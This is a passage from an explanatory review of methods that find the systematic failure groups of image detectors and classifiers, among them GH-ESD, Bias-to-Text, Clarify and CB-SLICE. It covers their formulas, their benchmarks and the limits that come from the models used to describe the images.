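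The Apple team designed its own method, GH-ESD, for object detection, where a network draws a box around each object, and for segmentation, where it marks the object's exact outline. A network may miss only one of ten bicycles in an image, so the method examines individual regions. The method has three steps.

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a short description of the task and lists hypotheses about how a network might fail, such as "bicycle at night". Separately, a vision-language model describes regions from a sample of the images. The language model picks out recurring properties in these descriptions and turns them into further hypotheses.

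**Matching regions.** A smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers whether a hypothesis is true of a region. The method uses the model's scores for "yes" and "no" to calculate

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the scores are 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the match is 0.82.

If darkness causes the failures, the network should make more errors on regions that match "bicycle at night" more strongly. The method tests this by sorting the regions with a match above 0.5 and fitting a straight line to the errors in each of a series of overlapping windows. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2, which means the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in the match.

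This rule can reject an obvious blind spot. If the network missed every bicycle with a match above 0.5, the error rate would be 100% throughout and the slope would be 0. The rule can also accept a coincidence. If a window has five regions with matches of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the network gets only the last two wrong, the slope is 30, far above the threshold.

The team also tried a rank correlation that had to be both strong and statistically significant. It worked about as well as the slope, with an F1 of 0.78 against 0.77, and the result held up after a correction for multiple tests. This makes coincidence less of a concern, but it doesn't help when the error rate is constant. The trend check improved F1 by only 3.7% on average over a simple threshold on the error rate.

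### A benchmark for detection and segmentation

To test the method, the Apple team built GESD, a set of about 12,000 street scenes, faces and everyday photographs. They ran four object detectors and one segmentation network on the images and pooled the errors. Most of the networks are CNNs, and one of the detectors, DETR, combines a CNN with a transformer. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors and defined 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each slice.

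Finally, the team replaced all predictions outside the 42 slices with the correct answers. As in SpotCheck, this leaves only the listed failures to find, which makes scoring possible. It also makes the search easier than with a real detector, which would make unrelated errors too.

The table shows the share of each slice's best-matching objects that belonged to the right expert slice. HiBug2 used the same language model as GH-ESD here.

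| Objects counted | GH-ESD | HiBug2 | HiBug | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Top 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Top 20 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

GH-ESD had almost no advantage over HiBug2 on the top five objects, but it stayed accurate further down the list. The scores for FACTS are hard to interpret because FACTS was made for classification. The team adapted it by counting a whole image as an error if any box in it was wrong.

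The methods differ more in how much a developer would have to read. GH-ESD returned 102 hypotheses, of which 74% matched an expert slice, and together they covered 90% of the expert slices. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% matched, and they covered 71%. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged the matches, so it may have favoured its own wording.

Hypotheses from the task description alone scored 0.62 on the top ten, and those from the images scored 0.21. Most of GH-ESD's success therefore comes from information already in the language model about which conditions are difficult for object detectors. That is useful, but it is less encouraging for finding failures peculiar to one dataset, which nobody would predict from a task description.

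On segmentation, GH-ESD had an average precision-at-10 of 0.805 and scored 0 on only one of the 21 slices, surfboards on land.

The team also used one of the descriptions, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to improve a detector. They fine-tuned a Faster R-CNN on photographs of bicycles, once normally and once with more weight on difficult groups of images. Normal fine-tuning raised its mean average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, and weighted fine-tuning raised it to 33.6. But the weighted version also used a learning rate five times as high, so the description may not account for all of the improvement.

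### Blind spots in the describing model

These methods are limited by the blind spots of the model that captions, tags or matches the images, because it can name only what it recognises. If a captioning model writes "a white cat on a sofa" for a photo of a white dog, Bias-to-Text can't return "white dog". Kim and colleagues warn that captioning models trained on web images may describe medical scans or satellite photographs poorly, where an unnoticed failure could do the most harm.

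The problem is worse if the model that scores the keywords is related to the model being examined. For their ImageNet analysis, Kim and colleagues examined a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and scored the keywords with another version of CLIP. If both versions confuse the same things, the score may miss those failures.

Kim and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text with five captioning models, and all five produced the keywords "man" for blond hair and "forest" and "beach" for the bird images. Only ClipCap produced "lake", but it didn't produce "boat", which the other four did. The choice of captioning model therefore doesn't affect whether Bias-to-Text finds the strongest biases in these datasets, but it might affect whether it finds weaker ones.

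The Apple team tested GH-ESD with different models on the most biased version of NICO++. Precision-at-10 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 across three language models for proposing hypotheses, but it varied much more with the model that matched hypotheses to images. SigLIP, which compares embeddings as CLIP does, scored 0.51, while Qwen scored 0.69 and GPT-4o scored 0.71. GPT-4o took five minutes per 1,000 images, compared with ten seconds for Qwen.

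Lee and colleagues compared automatic descriptions with human ones. In their system, Clarify, a person looks at correctly and incorrectly classified images of one class side by side and completes a sentence about what the AI often gets wrong. CLIP then divides the images by how well they fit the description, and the person sees how well that division predicts the errors.

The researchers themselves used Clarify on ImageNet and described a difficult group of images in each of 31 classes. The classifier was right on 21.1% of these images. It was right on 45.2% of the images in the groups defined by Bias-to-Text's top keyword for the same classes, so those groups were much easier. The top keyword was never the same as the human description, which was among the top ten keywords in only five classes.

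The keywords went wrong in different ways for different classes. For bighorn sheep, the top keyword was "goat", which is close to the class name, while the researchers wrote "rocky hillside". For spotlights, it was "street lamp", which applied to only one image. Each class has only 50 validation images, so a keyword taken from the captions of misclassified images often applies to just one or two of them.

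The comparison favours Clarify because Lee and colleagues used only classes in which they had already found a failure, and they had automatic keywords to start from. Their ImageNet classifier was also a transformer, so the result may not carry over to CNNs. The comparison also doesn't isolate what the captioning model failed to recognise, because some of the bad keywords came from the scoring. None of these experiments planted a failure tied to a property that the describing model can't detect, which would be a more direct test.

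Having people write the descriptions doesn't remove the problem entirely. Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people, who didn't need to know anything about machine learning, to describe the failures of a CNN bird classifier. Retraining with their descriptions raised accuracy on the worst group from 63.4% to 69.8% on average, and to 82.5% with the best description. Overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1% on average. Even with a perfect description, the system still needs CLIP to find the images it applies to.

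### Taking the words from the network itself

Konforti and colleagues also object that an outside model's description may fit the images but have nothing to do with why the network failed. For one group of misclassified women, Bias-to-Text returned "native" and Domino returned "man". Their method, CB-SLICE, avoids this problem by working only on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then classify the image from those concepts.

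CB-SLICE begins by looking for concepts that affect the errors. For each misclassified image, it switches concept $i$ off and on and measures how much the predicted class probabilities change:

$$T_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\,\text{KL}(\hat{y}_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\,\text{KL}(\hat{y}_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat{y})$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, $\hat{y}$ is the original prediction, and $\hat{y}_{i=0}$ and $\hat{y}_{i=1}$ are the predictions with the concept off and on. The method keeps the ten concepts with the highest average in each class.

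This score is higher for concepts that the network is unsure about. Suppose a network gives an image of a dog indoors a 0.2 probability of being a dog, and switching on the concept "muzzle" would raise that to 0.9. The divergence between the two predictions is about 1.15. The networks in these experiments treat a concept below 0.5 as absent, so switching it off changes nothing. If the network gave "muzzle" a probability of 0.4, the score would be 0.46. At 0.01, a much more serious mistake, the score would be only 0.01. The filter still helped in a test on Waterbirds, where the selected concepts produced better slices than the full set.

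CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images by their concept predictions, so the images in a slice tend to have the same true concepts and the same mistakes. To describe a slice, it picks the concepts that, if changed, would most affect which slice an image belongs to. The developer can also see whether the network predicted each of these concepts correctly.

In one Waterbirds slice, the network mistook land birds for water birds. CB-SLICE linked the errors to a wrong prediction of "medium size", a concept that goes with water birds in about 94% of cases. The background alone seems unlikely to explain them, because the network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In other slices, the network predicted all the listed concepts correctly and still chose the wrong class, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. Developers would fix these two problems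 differently, but they couldn't distinguish them from a keyword such as "ocean".

The table gives precision-at-10 for concept bottleneck models trained end to end. The models used a ResNet-18 on three of the datasets and a small CNN on MNIST-Sum, where the task is to add two handwritten digits. A DenseNet-121 gave similar results on Waterbirds.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
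| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Part of this advantage comes from clustering only the errors, as Konforti and colleagues acknowledge. On MetaShift, their accuracy figures imply that 31 of the 41 misclassified cats were outdoors and 29 of the 42 misclassified dogs were indoors. Sorting the errors by class would therefore give a precision of about 0.72. CB-SLICE beats that baseline, but by a smaller margin than it beats HiBug2.

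The method takes a lot of computation if the developer doesn't already have a concept bottleneck model. Konforti and colleagues trained their ordinary networks on photographs for 25 passes through the data and the concept bottleneck models for 400 or 450. The new model may also fail differently from the one the developer wants to understand, so a faithful explanation of its errors may not apply to the original. On MetaShift, the ordinary ResNet-18 recognised 76% of dogs indoors, while the concept bottleneck model recognised 42%.

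CB-SLICE also needs a list of concepts, and it can't name a failure that depends on a property missing from that list. The Waterbirds models needed labels for 112 properties of the birds and four backgrounds, and the CelebA models needed labels for 39 facial attributes. Sparse autoencoders can extract features without such a list, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. MetaShift had no suitable labels, so Konforti and colleagues used CLIP to identify the concepts in each image. The descriptions for that dataset therefore depend on what CLIP can recognise.
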